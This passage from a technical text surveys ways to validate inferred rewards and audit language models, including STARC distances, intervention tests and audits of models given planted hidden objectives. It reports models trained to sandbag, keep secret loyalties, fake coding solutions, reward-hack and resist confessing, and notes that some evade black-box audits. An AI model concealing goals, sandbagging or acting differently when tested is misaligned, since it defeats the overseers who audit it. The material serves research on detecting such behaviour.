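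Training a new agent on the inferred reward is another way to test it, and this is how *The Alignment Auditor* exposed the reward for sentence fragments. The test does not require choosing a coverage distribution, but it takes a lot of compute, and a good reward can fail it if the training goes badly.

### STARC and regret

Regret is how much true reward an agent loses by following the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards limits the regret of the best policy under the inferred reward, if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter. However, this limit grows with the size of the rewards, and large rewards may have little effect on which policy is best.

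Suppose a tool succeeds half the time. One reward function gives +1,001 for success and −999 for failure, while another gives +999 and −1,001. Both give 0 for leaving the tool alone. Using the tool is therefore worth +1 on average under the first and −1 under the second, so the best action differs. Yet the EPIC distance between them for this decision is below 0.001, because it is based on a correlation that the large values dominate.

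*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoids this. A STARC distance removes shaping and also averages each action's reward over its possible outcomes. It then scales both rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. In the tool example, the averages are +1 and −1, so the distance is as large as possible.

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. If the inferred reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, Skalse and colleagues prove that

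$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant. A small distance therefore guarantees that switching to a policy the inferred reward prefers can lose only a small part of the possible range of return. They also prove a lower bound: some switch always loses at least another constant times the range times $d$. A large distance is therefore never a false alarm about the worst case. EPIC provides neither guarantee in this form.

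A STARC distance applies to one environment, because the averages used to calculate it depend on how likely each outcome is. To find out whether a reward will work after deployment, an analyst has to calculate the distance with the deployment environment's transition probabilities.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The estimates were less accurate for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should have been 0 apart, and 1.71 between opposite rewards. The order of the rewards was still right, but an analyst could not have relied on the distances themselves.

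Published distances between rewards also need careful reading because their scales differ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and describes unrelated rewards as about 0.5 apart. If the distance being halved is the ordinary straight-line distance, the correct figure is 0.71.

### Auditing models with planted objectives

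A developer may not be able to write down a language model's true reward, but researchers can train a model to have a particular objective and ask auditors to find it without being told what it is. The best-known exercise of this kind is in Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that exercise found the model's hidden objective, which concerned reward hacking. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

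People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language-model agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models.

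The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had ordinary chat access.

| Additional access | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, or having it write a user's message or continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with another model generating many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
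| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The auditor could make ten predictions and was counted as successful if at least one was correct. The percentages therefore do not measure how often its leading suspicion was right, or how often it would accuse a harmless model.

Access to activations did not help consistently. On models taught through documents and given the weaker training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The type of training mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

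Some planted objectives are even harder to find through queries alone. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five fixed techniques never exposed a model's secret loyalty unless auditors knew whom it served, even if they already knew what activated it.

### Do planted goals resemble ordinary ones?

An audit method that works on planted goals may not work on goals that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged through more diffuse changes. Researchers also thought of the planted behaviours in advance.

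Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that training a model to follow a hidden rule can damage it in ways that affect an audit. They re-examined 80 small models that others had trained to follow such rules, for example about when to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Their reasoning was also easy to tell apart from the original's, scoring 47% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable. Retraining the models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation restored much of what had been lost. In the models that regained the most general ability, the rules also became easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words.

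They then trained models with three medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions that reliably showed the bias. The race bias was easiest to find and the age bias hardest. Chat-only audits did better on models whose reasoning openly mentioned the bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

Better-preserved models were sometimes easier to audit and sometimes harder. Among the race-biased models, those with better medical knowledge showed more of the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49), but among the gender-biased models, those with better chat quality showed less (−0.40). We therefore can't correct an audit's success rate by assuming that realistic models are always easier or always harder to audit.

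Wang and colleagues treat closeness to the original model as a sign of realism. This is a sensible way to avoid accidental damage, but a model that acquired a goal in ordinary training might also have changed a great deal. Their study includes no such models for comparison. Failure on planted goals is therefore good evidence against an audit method, but success is weaker evidence for it.

### Changing the situation

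In an intervention test, the analyst changes the actual agent's environment, incentives or information so that the candidate explanations predict different behaviour. The analyst writes down these predictions before running the test.

In the approval example, the analyst could stop all replies to requests and make sure the agent knows this. If the agent is rewarded for asking, it should ask 80% of the time under $R_1$ and 35% under $R_2$. If it is rewarded for receiving approval, asking is no better or worse than waiting, so it should ask 50% of the time. With 200 decisions, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the three predictions. A result of 10% would be evidence against all three.

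This check works only if the agent has noticed the change. An agent that had not noticed it would still ask 80% of the time under either reward, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that $R_1$ was right.

Fixing the predictions in advance matters because an analyst can explain almost any result afterwards. If the agent asked 60% of the time, someone who favoured $R_1$ could decide that the change had made the agent more erratic. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an analyst can reconcile any reward with any behaviour by assuming a suitable planner.

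Some of the earlier examples are also interventions. A faulty test that only broken code can pass changes the agent's incentive, and a hint that reveals the fault changes the information it has. Zhou and Ackerman's essay experiment changed an incentive, but the predicted improvement in the essays did not occur.

Sometimes the explanation being tested predicts no change. If a benchmark score measures ability at a task, rewording the questions without changing their meaning should not systematically change the score, but Jo and Wilson found that it often did. They also show that the number of rewordings needed for a given precision rises with the variance of the wording effect, so a model whose scores have twice the standard deviation between wordings needs about four times as many.

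A successful prediction supports every explanation that implies it, not just the one the analyst prefers. If the agent can recognise a test, the result may also hold only in tests. Making the change look like an ordinary fault, such as an approval service outage, would reduce that risk.

### Comparing behaviour with activations

Evidence from activations can strengthen a conclusion drawn from behaviour, but it adds less if the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and a behavioural test and an activation test each flag 90% of those models and 10% of the others. One flag raises the probability of a hidden goal to 50%. Two flags raise it to 90% if the tests' errors are independent. If both tests always make mistakes on the same models, the probability stays at 50% after the second flag.

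Shared errors can easily arise. An analyst might train a program to recognise deception in activations, using labels from a language-model judge that read the transcripts. If the judge mistakes confusion for deception, the program will learn to do the same, and its agreement with the judge will not independently confirm the judge's labels. It would be better to train the program on runs in which the researchers controlled what the agent knew, and test it on different tasks.

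Two methods can also miss the same cases. Among Wang and colleagues' race-biased models, those with worse medical knowledge tended to show less of the bias in both their written reasoning and their activations. An auditor who found no bias in either place might treat the two results as independent evidence that the model was unbiased, when its poor medical knowledge had hidden the bias from both methods.

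Gleave and colleagues suggest that when several methods infer similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different assumptions, but methods that all assume waiting is worth 0 can all infer $R_1$ for an agent whose reward is $R_2$.

Changing a model's activations can also produce misleading behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they did not have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads.

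Activations were more useful when they suggested a question that the auditor could test through behaviour. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the auditor using chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the auditor to ask about policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. For the models that faked programming solutions, the same tool showed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor asked only general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

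### The checks side by side

| Check | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated recovery | Whether the estimator returns the value that produced the data | Whether real agents follow the model; values nobody simulated |
| Simulation-based calibration | Whether the computed posteriors have the right centre and width, on average over the prior | Whether real agents follow the model; accuracy for one unusual agent |
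| Posterior predictive check | Whether the model reproduces chosen features of the log | Features nobody chose; other values that predict the same log |
| Held-out prediction | Whether the fit carries over to new runs | Values that differ only in other environments |
| EPIC or STARC distance from a known reward | Whether the method finds the right reward on a test system | Transitions outside the comparison; systems whose reward is unknown |
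| Retraining on the inferred reward | Whether a new agent behaves as intended when it pursues that reward | Other environments; other rewards that produce the same behaviour |
| Planted-objective audit | Whether auditors can find a goal that researchers put there | Goals from ordinary training; false accusations, unless harmless models are included |
| Intervention | Whether a prediction fixed in advance holds when the situation changes | Other explanations with the same prediction; behaviour when the agent does not suspect a test |
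| Comparison with activations | Whether internal evidence supports the explanation of the behaviour | Errors that both methods share |
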